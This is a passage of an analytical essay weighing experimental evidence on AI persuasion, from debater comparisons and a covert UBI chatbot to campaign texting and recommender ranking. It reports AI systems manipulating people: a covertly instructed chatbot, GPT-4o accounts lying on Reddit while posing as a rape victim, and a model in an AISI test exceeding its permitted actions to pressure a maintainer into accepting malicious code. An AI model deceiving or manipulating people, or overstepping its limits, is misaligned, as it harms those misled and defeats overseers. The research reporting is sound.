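AI was more persuasive than every human group on all ten proposals. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive individual moved listeners by 9.9 percentage points, 4 points less than the AI average. Of the listeners who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person. Many of them may not have moved far, since someone who starts at 45 needs to gain only a few points to change sides.

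Before a second attempt, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them. They could talk to it, read its instructions, see how much each of their own conversations had changed the listener's opinion, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by about 1 percentage point, which could be chance.

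The setting suited the AI because canvassers, who usually talk to people face to face, had to type. The platform also didn't let anyone paste in prepared text or start writing before the listener replied. All the persuaders were strangers to their listeners, so the results may not apply to persuasion by a friend or a doctor.

### The AI at human speed

The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and sent them in under a second. A debater wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. In the second experiment, the researchers limited some AIs to roughly the debaters' reply length and speed.

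When restricted, the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters. The estimated difference between them was 0.0 pp, with a margin of error of less than 2 pp. The unrestricted AI beat the restricted one by 4.2 pp and made about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with 12. Listeners rated the restricted AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it. They also felt somewhat less understood, but that difference was only about half as large.

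Across all the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for only 75%. Listeners were almost no more likely to think a persuader dishonest when a larger share of the persuader's claims were inaccurate. The listeners' epistemic vigilance was weak, although they had little at stake and perhaps little time to check anything.

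The restriction changed both length and speed, so it can't show which mattered more. Length also isn't a reliable measure of the number of claims. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, telling the AI to be concise cut its words by 52% but its claims by only about a third. In the expert study, the restricted AI likewise made a claim about every 30 words, compared with about every 50 for the unrestricted AI.

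The debaters' 54% increase amounted to about 1.6 extra claims, which implies that they made only four or five per conversation after coaching. The restricted AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive. Each of the debaters' claims therefore seems to have been more persuasive, perhaps because they chose or presented them better. Alternatively, the AI may have been at its worst in short messages, since its instructions to include many facts suit long ones.

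It isn't clear why making more claims persuades people. Each claim might add a little, or a long list might just look like a strong case. A long, instant reply may also give listeners less opportunity to think of objections. Or most claims may have no effect on a given listener, but making 37 of them raises the chance of including one that does. If so, the AI is making many claims to compensate for being unable to predict which will work, and a persuader with more insight could get the same result with two or three sentences.

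### What remains after ten months

In September 2026 the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the listeners again, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 pp. In the *Science* experiments, conversations with GPT-4o kept about 40% of their effect after one month, so most of the fading may happen early, though the two studies used different models.

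A lasting effect of 1.9 percentage points is small, but it came from a single chat of about 15 minutes with a stranger. Nobody yet knows whether regular conversations would make the effect last.

### From opinions to actions

The fourth expert experiment measured real donations. Its 18 canvassers came from a fundraising firm that had raised more than £820,000 for Save the Children. After the conversation, each listener decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more and those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3p more.

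The AI raised more than three times as much as the professionals, but its lead was only about 15p per person, out of money the researchers had just given them. When the researchers offered listeners another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. A 15p difference is weak support for Clark's conclusion in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter that covered the first version of the study, that if AI can out-persuade people, "those who control AI can change society".

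Signing a petition is free, but it is at least a public act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults in which AIs asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. To sign, participants had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. Talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

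The approaches that changed the most opinions did not get the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinion but the worst of the eight strategies at getting them to sign. Helping them plan when and how to act got more of them to sign, and letting the AI mix all the strategies worked best, with an effect of 23.7 percentage points.

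The low correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. With only eight strategies, the true correlation could be nearly 0.8, and all eight raised signing by similar amounts, which left little variation to explain. Better evidence is that the AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, but raised signing mainly among those who did. So its effect on signing came more from getting sympathisers to act than from turning opponents into activists. The technician agrees with the rule against plugging in the cable, so is not a sympathiser.

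The choice of strategy made so little difference that Hackenburg and colleagues suggest the main bottleneck in getting people to act may be getting them to engage at all. That supports the sceptics, at least for actions as easy as signing a petition.

An AI might persuade people better by manipulating them than by arguing with them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested this with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The model had a hidden goal of influencing their views on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. One version was told to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear and guilt. Another had the same goal but no such instructions, and was told not to deceive anyone. A control group read one-sided information cards instead.

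In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained a manipulative technique, compared with 8.8% of the second's. Both versions changed more opinions than the cards did, but the first was not significantly better than the second. Outside the policy conversations, the first version did better on some measures, such as getting more people to switch their preferred supplement. Overall, using manipulative techniques more often didn't reliably increase influence.

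That counts against the idea that people have obvious weaknesses that any unscrupulous persuader can exploit. But the model was following a list of familiar tricks, and the experiment didn't test whether a cleverer system could invent new ones. The results in India also differed from those in the other two countries on nearly every measure, so findings from British participants alone may not hold elsewhere.

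### Speed or intelligence?

Sceptics can fairly say these experiments show that the AI writes fast, not that it understands people deeply. When it had to write at human speed, it lost its advantage over human persuaders. Personal information about the listener barely helped it, and its inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as its accurate ones.

If the AI's only advantage is speed, it may already have used up much of it. The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words in an average conversation. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, that takes eight minutes to read, more than half of a 14-minute conversation. If the AI filled all 14 minutes with text and made as many claims per word as the restricted version did, it could make about 115 claims, three times as many as now. The earlier threefold increase, from 12 claims to 37, came with a gain of 4.2 pp, so this one might add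 about 4 pp more. That estimate is generous, because it leaves the listener no time to reply. A superintelligence whose only advantage was faster writing would therefore be only slightly more persuasive in such a conversation than the models people already use.

The opposite view is that producing relevant claims instantly is itself a form of intelligence. Any computer can print 300 words in a second, but they are unlikely to persuade anyone unless something has worked out what to say. All the models in the *Science* experiments could write quickly, yet the larger ones were more persuasive than smaller ones with the same post-training. The debaters spent about 16 hours, over both rounds, preparing to discuss ten proposals they had chosen, while the AI did not prepare for any of them. A person who could answer any objection at once with several relevant facts would seem brilliant, and standard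 intelligence tests measure mental speed.

The tie is also impressive. Even without its main advantage, the restricted AI matched world-class debaters who had spent eight hours learning from the AI that beat them, so the result doesn't suggest that machines are poor persuaders.

Part of this disagreement is about words, since it depends on whether quick recall counts as intelligence. The dispute about superintelligence depends on how much persuasion would improve with better judgement about what to say, and the restricted condition gives the most direct evidence on that. It suggests that at human speed, the models of 2025 and 2026 chose and phrased their arguments about as well as the best debaters, but no better. This result describes current models and gives no reason to think that AI judgement can't improve further.

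Newer models may also fit more claims into each message. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a newer model, given one of the *Science* study's persuasion prompts, made 2.9 times as many claims per message as the models in that study. The newer model is the most obvious explanation, but the comparison wasn't controlled, so there may be others.

### Why the ceiling is still unknown

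The 2024 forecast that single messages would reach a ceiling has held up fairly well. GPT-4.5 probably used more than five times as much computing power as GPT-4o, but its written messages moved people by only 0.8 percentage points more, on a different set of issues. However, letting the same models hold a conversation raised their effect by 40–50%. A limit on one method of persuasion therefore doesn't limit a model's overall persuasiveness, because the model can switch to another method.

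If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 1.6 percentage points to the average effect, raising it from 10.6 points to 40 would take more than 18 such increases, which is unrealistic. So making today's kind of model bigger will not produce anything like mind control. But a superintelligence would presumably differ from GPT-4.5 in more than size, and OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o over seven months increased its persuasiveness by more than a hundredfold increase in computing power would at that rate.

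The experiments also gave the AIs little chance to discover new ways to persuade. People wrote the strategies, and the reward model could choose only among 12 or 20 drafts of the next reply. A superintelligence could consider far more possibilities and plan a conversation over weeks. Whether this would help depends on whether much better messages exist, and testing systems that can't find such messages doesn't tell us whether they exist.

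Researchers can't ethically run the most informative tests, such as trying to talk people out of their savings, and Akbulut and colleagues deliberately kept the possible harm in their study low. The evidence therefore covers opinions, signatures and very small sums of money. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) takes persuasion to include building relationships, inventing ideologies and changing which ideas people are willing to consider. A short chat with a stranger tests only a few of these skills. Linch thinks people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or hacking.

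Better models, training and instructions have mostly brought gains of a few points. Superpersuasion in its strongest sense would look much more likely if each new model had doubled the effect of the last, or if one had suddenly been able to change almost anyone's mind. The small gains are some evidence against easily found weaknesses in the human mind, but much weaker evidence against weaknesses that only a superintelligence could find.

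The researchers also paid these participants to talk, and most people an AI might try to persuade have no such reason to listen.

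## Will people listen outside an experiment?

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A company that wanted to change its users' minds would presumably be subtler, and have its chatbot bring up a political idea only when the conversation was already heading that way. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports the results of testing such a chatbot, built by the political scientists Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla. Its users chose what to talk about, unlike the participants in most earlier experiments.

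### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

In the summer of 2026 the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, offering to pay them to take part in a chatbot study. Only 4,423 people signed up, fewer than one in a thousand. The chatbot ran on existing models and worked much like ChatGPT, and people could transfer their preferences from the assistant they normally used. For the first four weeks the researchers paid participants to do ordinary tasks with it, such as planning trips, to get them used to it. Average trust in the chatbot rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

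The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to everybody. The chatbot was told to add a sentence or two about UBI to conversations about subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation, at most once per conversation and only where it fitted naturally. The other 1,738 people used the same chatbot without the instruction. At the end of the eight weeks, 632 of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

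UBI was meant to be an easy case. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, it appeals to people in both parties, and it relates to work and money, which people already discuss with chatbots. AI companies also have some interest in promoting it as a response to job losses that AI might cause.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, which was barely distinguishable from zero, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD. In a ballot on the proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by an estimated 21 percentage points and the covert chatbot by an estimated 1, which is well within the margin of error. Weekly surveys showed no sign of an effect building up.

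### Why the covert chatbot failed

Many participants never encountered the message. The average participant in the covert group had about 65 conversations during the eight weeks, and UBI came up in about two of them. The researchers had expected nearly everyone to encounter it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news digest and put suggested economic topics on its home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had had at least one conversation that mentioned UBI.

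A persuader can have someone's attention and still have few opportunities to raise a particular subject. In this case, the chatbot had plenty of its users' attention, but they were asking about recipes and spreadsheets. Sceptics usually overlook this distinction and treat attention as something a persuader either has or lacks.

The people who did get the message weren't moved much either. The 0.034 SD is an intent-to-treat effect, so it includes people the message never reached. Among the people who answered the final survey, the instruction raised the share who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. (This is lower than 60% partly because the chatbot sometimes mentioned UBI without arguing that side.) If the people who never heard the argument didn't shift at all, the average shift among those who did was 0.034 divided by 0.51, or about 0.067 SD (0.068 using the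 unrounded data).

The open conversation was about ten times as effective as the covert chatbot. If everyone had heard the chatbot's argument, its effect would have roughly doubled, but it would still have been only about a fifth of the open conversation's. That remaining gap comes from the weakness of the message when it did arrive. This counts against the simplest version of the bottleneck argument, in which AI persuades people easily once it reaches them.

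One likely reason for the weakness is that the covert conversations included little about UBI. Sentences that named it totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 per open conversation. In the laboratory, AI's advantage came from long messages packed with facts.

The comparison also somewhat favored the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while many of the covert arguments were weeks old by the final survey. Among participants who had written something that gave the chatbot an opening in the 24 hours before that survey, the estimated effect of hearing the argument was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the open conversation's. Participants were not randomly assigned to this group, so the figure is only a rough guide.

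Hearing the argument more often made no visible difference. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings they would give the chatbot to persuade them. The top third went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but were no more persuaded.

A pilot study suggests that secrecy wasn't the main problem. During the first month, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to stress the benefits of social media for mental health to some participants and to give the others a balanced account. They also paid people to discuss social media with it. The biased version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD relative to the balanced one. The effect fell to 0.10 SD three weeks later and was indistinguishable from zero after nine weeks. A hidden bias can therefore change people's views for a while if they are already discussing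 the subject, but users of the UBI chatbot rarely discussed UBI with it.

### What users noticed

Nobody told the covert group about the instruction, but some of them seem to have sensed it. They rated the chatbot 0.13 SD higher than the control group did on whether it was trying to persuade them, and 0.12 SD higher on whether it felt biased. They were also 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences are small, about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale. The covert group trusted the chatbot about as much as the other participants did and sent it about as many messages. But the researchers paid all participants for each week in which they held ten conversations, so we can't tell from the number of messages whether dissatisfied users would otherwise have left.

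A company that pushed harder would be easier to catch. People in the open conversation rated their chatbot 1.55 SD higher on trying to persuade them than a control group rated a chatbot that discussed autumn. Velez and colleagues conclude that changing a chatbot's instructions may not be enough to persuade people both effectively and secretly. They say outside auditors could also detect covert persuasion by sending the chatbot the same prompts over time and checking whether its answers had become more political. This would work best against a chatbot that pushed everyone in the same direction. Their own chatbot argued opposite sides to different people, so an auditor would have needed accounts with known opinions to detect the persuasion.

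The researchers say that their design could have made covert persuasion look either easier or harder than it is. They studied a single issue on which they expected persuasion to be easy, and they paid people to use the chatbot often. But they also gave the models a deliberately restrained instruction and did not train them to be more persuasive, and participants knew the study might expose them to persuasion. Most participants stayed with the default model, DeepSeek V3.2, and only 28% ever used Claude Sonnet 5, which had been more persuasive in the earlier test of single conversations. The study gives little evidence of what a determined company could achieve over several years with a model trained for the purpose.

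A chatbot would have even fewer chances to persuade people about elections. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of American users' conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in the last week of September 2026. About 0.51% of the conversations concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01% users asked for advice on how to vote.

They accept that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election. Suppose 40% of voters use one company's chatbot and it moves one in a hundred of them to another candidate. That candidate's share of the vote rises by 0.4 points, which would be enough to decide some elections, though changing someone's choice of candidate is probably harder than changing their opinion about UBI.

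### What it costs to start a conversation

A political campaign that doesn't own a popular chatbot has to get people to talk to one. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates what this would cost. Like Zaller's model of public opinion, the framework distinguishes between receiving a message and accepting it.

Two survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in total measured acceptance. Some participants talked to a chatbot, and others watched either a three-minute video of a teacher or a real campaign advert of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot and the videos were about equally persuasive. In the first experiment, both increased support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Support rose by about 13 percentage points immediately and was still about 5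 points higher a month later. The chatbots ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a current model might well do better.

To measure the cost of getting people to listen, the researchers spent $199.74 on adverts on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat, and 55 people wrote at least one message. Each conversation cost $3.68, including 5 cents for running the model. If each had the 5-point lasting effect found in the survey experiment, persuading one extra person would take 20 conversations and cost about $74. Offering people $1 to chat reduced this to $53, and recruiting from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, reduced it to $48.

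Showing someone a video advert costs about 5 cents, but people pay less attention to adverts at home than in a paid survey. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of the effect measured in the survey would remain at home, and used the most pessimistic answer, 1%. That gives the advert a lasting effect of 0.05 percentage points, so a campaign must show it 2,000 times to persuade one person, at a cost of $100. The researchers did not reduce the chatbot's effect in the same way.

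The chatbot is cheaper only because of this difference. The experts' median answer was 14%, which would lower the cost of the advert to about $7. The table shows this figure alongside the researchers' own.

| Method | Cost per viewing or conversation | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advert, 1% of survey effect | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |
| Video advert, 14% of survey effect | $0.05 | 0.7 pp | $7 |
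| Chatbot, unpaid Meta recruits | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta recruits offered $1 | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific recruits | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |

The estimate of the chatbot's effect should probably be lowered too, because Chen and colleagues found that people recruited through Meta engaged less with it than people from Prolific did. The study gives good evidence about the price of a conversation, but not about whether chatbots are cheaper than adverts.

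A feature in the journal *Science* later reported a result from the same study, in August 2026. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of the feature, says that 8,000 people were shown adverts offering a dollar to talk to an AI about politics, and that only 73 had a conversation of at least two turns. This was the $1 offer on Meta. In total, 8,253 people saw the advert, of whom 102 sent at least one message and 73 (0.9%) sent at least two. Most of the others probably scrolled past, as people do with nearly every advert, so the figure doesn't show that 99% of people would refuse to discuss politics with an AI.

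Low participation doesn't necessarily make chatbots worse than adverts. If a campaign showed the $1 offer to 100,000 people, about 885 would have a conversation of two messages or more, and a 5-point effect would persuade about 44 of them. Showing a video advert to all 100,000 would persuade 50 people under the pessimistic discount and 700 under the median one, so this comparison also depends mostly on a guess about adverts.

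Simon cites the study's cost estimates to argue that AI has made persuasion "dirt cheap", at least in theory, and calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He thinks getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. The cost estimates support him on attention. A large campaign could afford the $740,000 that 10,000 votes would cost at $74 each, but it would have to find 200,000 people willing to chat. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States.

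### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns put some of this into practice before the midterm elections of November 2026. One of the first AI-generated adverts of the Senate races appeared in January. Ken Paxton, who was challenging Senator John Cornyn for the Republican nomination, paid for the advert, which showed 40 seconds of Cornyn dancing with the Democratic candidate Jasmine Crockett (Deseret News, 2026).

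Tadepalli reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts and that Republicans, who did about 90% of the spending, lost heavily. He argues that if the adverts had been winning people over, there should have been a late swing to the Republicans that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a modest one. The Republicans might have lost by more without the adverts. An advert that persuaded people in September would already have affected the polls in October, and polls can be wrong by four points for many reasons unrelated to persuasion. The dancing senator advert mostly shows that AI can produce video cheaply. Viewers can't ask it questions, so we can infer little from its failure about the conversations that worked so well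 in the laboratory.

Text messages are a closer match. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat, used chatbots to text voters. Tadepalli, citing CBS News, reports that in one campaign only 1.7% of the voters contacted replied to the chatbot, and that 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, if a campaign texted 100,000 voters, 1,700 would reply and 170 to 340 would stay for an hour or more. If all 1,700 shifted by 12.9 points, as listeners did in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the average effect on the 100,000 would be about 0.2 points, which is too small for any election result or opinion poll to detect.

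The companies that sell these systems give higher figures. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, a partner at the texting firm Vector Political says that 5–10% of people respond and 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. The firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. That is lower than the 5–10% response rate, perhaps because many people received several texts.

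The reply rate doesn't measure the AI's skill. A Republican strategist told NPR that a person almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over only when the voter answers. Voters who ignore the first text are rejecting a person's message, and often campaign texts in general. A woman in Cleveland told NPR that she sometimes got five political texts a day and was "super, super annoyed". Jessica Alter, whose organisation helps Democrats with digital marketing, thinks that campaigns ruined texting by overusing it and that AI is a poor way to rescue channels people already hate. This supports the sceptics' claim that access is scarce, but the AI had no chance to improve access because it started only after the voter replied. Reply rates also don't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

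Campaigns were still in the early stages of using this technology. Convos, another AI texting company, had worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and had reached about half of its target of 100 for 2026 when NPR spoke to its chief executive. In its *2026 Member Survey* (2026), the American Association of Political Consultants asked members how AI had been most valuable to their work. The most common answer, at 38%, was drafting proposals and internal documents. Only 20% chose writing emails, texts or fundraising appeals, down from 26% a year earlier.

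Some campaigns also used AI to predict how voters would react. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Aaru, a company whose AI agents imitate local voters so that a campaign can poll them or test adverts on them. This is a simple version of the simulated listener that a superintelligence might use to rehearse its arguments. Republicans who have used Aaru say it represents local voters well, but matching voters' opinions is easier than predicting what would change them.

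The early stage of adoption explains why AI had little effect on the midterms as a whole, but not why the campaigns that did use chatbots got so few replies. If more campaigns used the same method, each would probably get even fewer replies, because voters would receive more texts.

### Covert operations and the ones nobody catches

Foreign governments have fewer scruples than campaigns and more reason to hide what they do. Since 2024 OpenAI has published reports on covert influence operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads, so none had reached much of a real audience. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

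Tadepalli gives a newer example from the Midas Project, which found hundreds of fake accounts arguing against American controls on chip exports to China. He doubts that they changed anyone's mind. He is probably right, since few people would change their view of trade policy because of one line from a stranger, but his doubt is based on impression rather than measurement.

These operations are a biased sample, because OpenAI can report only those it discovers, and careless ones are easier to find. The first report also dates from 2024, when the models were much weaker. The Breakout Scale measures how far content spreads, so an operation that held private conversations with a few hundred carefully chosen officials would score low.

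Linch describes a covert experiment that seems to have worked. Researchers in Zurich had GPT-4o post under false identities on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The AI accounts changed minds more successfully than 98% of the forum's human users. They also lied freely, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. OpenAI's own test had put GPT-4o's arguments at only about the 78th percentile of those from the same forum, which Linch takes as a sign that laboratory tests underestimate AI. That comparison isn't very reliable, because OpenAI asked people to rate the arguments and, according to Chen and colleagues, such ratings are a poor guide to which messages change minds. Still, the Zurich experiment shows an AI persuading strangers outside the laboratory who didn't know they were talking to an AI. It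 didn't have to win their attention, since everyone on the forum had asked for an argument.

An AI that needs to influence only one person might also succeed without leaving much public trace. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes an incident in one of the institute's own tests. A model assigned a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its permitted actions and tried to manipulate the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. Like the technician with the network cable, the maintainer was a single person with the right access. AISI also lists reports of state-linked groups using AI to create false identities and get hired as IT workers in Western companies. It cautions that such cases don't show how effective AI influence is.

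None of this justifies assuming that successful operations are common but hidden. Large-scale covert persuasion would show up in what chatbots say and accounts post, and probably in opinion surveys. A few successes with individuals could stay secret much more easily.

### Does laboratory persuasion carry over?

Tadepalli says that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the real world. He calls the studies "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have volunteered their attention, treat the AI as a trustworthy source by default, and probably don't hold their opinions very strongly. A canvasser, by contrast, first has to get people to listen.

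The eight-week experiment partly supports this explanation. The participants for both kinds of persuasion came from the same pool, so the tenfold difference in effect can't be due to one group being more gullible. It must come from the situation, including whether people were discussing the subject, how long the argument was and how soon afterwards the researchers measured the effect. But strength of opinion seems less important than Tadepalli suggests, at least for UBI. The covert effect was no smaller among people with strong views, and the evidence that the open effect was smaller among them depends on the method of analysis.

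Linch is more cautious. He guesses that AI's persuasive ability is currently between that of the median person and that of the median professional. The experiments suggest it is at the top of that range or above it, but Linch gives more weight to his overall impression that AI persuasion has had little impact in the world, though he is moderately uncertain. In a later essay, he argues that AI influence is well within the human range today but could soon exceed it.

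His ranking covers a wide range of skills, such as diplomacy, comedy and building relationships, so a low position is plausible even for an AI that wins arguments. But a lack of visible impact is a doubtful reason for ranking AI below human professionals, because they don't have much impact either, as Kalla and Broockman found for general elections. An AI could be better than all of them and still not change an election's result. A fair test would compare the AI with a human team that texts the same voters with the same opening message, but neither Tadepalli nor Linch has data from such a team.

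Tadepalli also treats persuasion as a rare case in which we can check whether AI's success in tests of a "fuzzy" skill, one that is hard to evaluate, carries over to real life. If it doesn't, he thinks AI's progress in other fuzzy tasks, such as research, may be less impressive than it looks. This doesn't follow if the AI fails to persuade people because nobody is listening, since that failure isn't evidence about its skill.

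There seems to be good evidence that today's AI can persuade people who are discussing a subject with it, but has great difficulty getting people to start that discussion. This conclusion is narrower than Tadepalli's "no" and more definite than Linch's ranking.

A more intelligent chatbot might do better with the same users. In the eight-week experiment, participants gave the chatbot about 18 openings each, by the researchers' estimate, and it used only 11% of them. A more intelligent one might recognise more openings, say more in 54 words, or lead a conversation about holiday plans towards the economy without seeming to. But it would still have to avoid annoying people, and participants who heard the argument more often were no more persuaded.

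The share of people the chatbot reached nearly doubled in the last three of those eight weeks, although the chatbot itself didn't get any cleverer. The researchers had changed the news story and suggested topics that people saw when they opened the chatbot.

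## How recommender systems could change people without understanding them

A recommender system is software that decides what each user of a platform sees and in what order. The isolated AI has great intelligence but only one screen and one technician. A recommender can't make or follow an argument, but it reaches enormous numbers of people every day and gets a response to every post it shows. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Human Compatible* (2019) that these algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent" but directly influence billions of people (quoted in Philosophies of Life's *Algorithms that change us*). If recommenders change people's minds, that would fit the sceptics' view that the channel limits influence, but it would also mean that a persuader with the right channel needn't be very clever.

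### How a feed ranks posts

In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan explains how platforms usually choose which posts to show. When someone opens the app, a quick, rough search picks a few hundred candidates from all the available posts. A slower model then predicts how likely the user is to engage with each candidate, mostly from how similar users responded to similar posts. The software combines these predictions into a score, sorts the posts by score and makes some adjustments, such as limiting how many come from one author. It records what the user does next, and the model learns from these records, so the user's clicks affect which posts they see later.

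The social network X, formerly Twitter, works this way. According to the description that X (2026) released with its code, a neural network predicts the probability of 15 actions for each post, such as liking it, replying to it, lingering on it or reporting it. The score is

score = sum of (weight of each action × its predicted probability)

The network has the same basic design as the chatbot Grok, but it works from a record of what the user has liked, replied to and shared. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights, though the description doesn't give the exact values of the weights. In Twitter's 2023 version, a reply counted as much as 27 reposts and a like as much as half a repost, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics.

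Suppose a user says in a survey that she wants more gardening and less politics. The table shows those three weights applied to invented predictions for three posts.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a repost | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insult to her political party | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2% | 0.548 |
| A friend's holiday photos | 5% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.160 |
| A guide to pruning roses | 4% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.057 |

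The insult's score is 0.5 × 0.005 + 1 × 0.005 + 27 × 0.02 = 0.548. She is eight times as likely to like the rose guide, but the insult ranks first because she occasionally argues with people who insult her party. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports a similar mismatch among real users, who did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected for them.

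The order depends heavily on the weights, which engineers choose. If pressing "not interested" also counted towards the score, with a weight of −50, and she had a 1% chance of pressing it on the insult, the insult's score would fall to 0.048 and it would come last. Facebook once gave resharing a post 30 times the weight of liking it. After finding that viral posts were more likely to contain misinformation, the company cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5 in 2020 but kept the weight of comments high. Narayanan suspects that this again rewarded divisive posts.

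Other platforms predict viewing time. YouTube ranks videos mainly by how long it expects the user to watch. If one user in ten would watch a video for 20 minutes and the others wouldn't click on it, the expected time is two minutes. If half of users would watch another video for one minute, its expected time is only half a minute, although five times as many people would click on it.

The software can do all this without any information about why people click. Narayanan gives the example of adverts showing earwax or toenail fungus. Very few people click on any given advert, so if one person in a thousand clicks on one of these out of morbid curiosity, the system counts the advert as a success, with no record of everyone else's disgust.

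### One click or a long sequence

A ranker that predicts the next click may still change its users. Someone who sees insults every day may become angrier, and the model will then learn from the angrier person's clicks. But the score for each post counts only the response to that post, so the system does not rank a post higher for changing the user.

Reinforcement learning can instead train a recommender to maximise engagement over a long sequence of posts. A post that a user is unlikely to click on may then be worth showing if it makes that user click more later.

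Suppose a user clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones, but seeing ten right-wing posts would annoy them enough to raise their click rate on left-wing posts to 60%. A system that predicts only the next click always shows left-wing posts, and over 30 posts it gets 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. A system that plans ahead can start with ten right-wing posts and get 10 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.6 = 13 clicks. The extra click comes from making the user more partisan. Over 20 posts, the same plan would get 7 clicks instead of 8. With these numbers, annoying the user gets more clicks only if the system plans more than 25 posts ahead.

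Planning ahead can also benefit users. Facebook found that sending more notifications increased engagement at first but reduced it over a year. A system that maximised engagement over a year would therefore send fewer notifications than one that maximised it over a week.

### Russell's claim

In *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that the way to get the most clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they like. People with extreme political views are easier to predict, he writes, so the algorithm learns to change its users to get more clicks. He names the resurgence of fascism as one consequence. His *If We Succeed* (2022) makes the more cautious and general point that a machine might gradually mould people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, much as propaganda already does.

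The forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing…* quotes the 2019 passage and accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change people to make them more predictable, but doubts that current ones do. It argues that changing people is hard, so any gain in predictability would probably be tiny compared with random noise and with the gain from showing them what they already like. The post also distinguishes changing what people want from telling them what exists. If a recommender introduces someone to a YouTube channel they enjoy, their next few clicks become easier to predict, but their tastes may not have changed.

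A commenter on *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?* adds that training might favour extreme political content even if that content made nobody more predictable, because it also gets immediate clicks. A feed full of extreme posts is therefore weak evidence for Russell's explanation.

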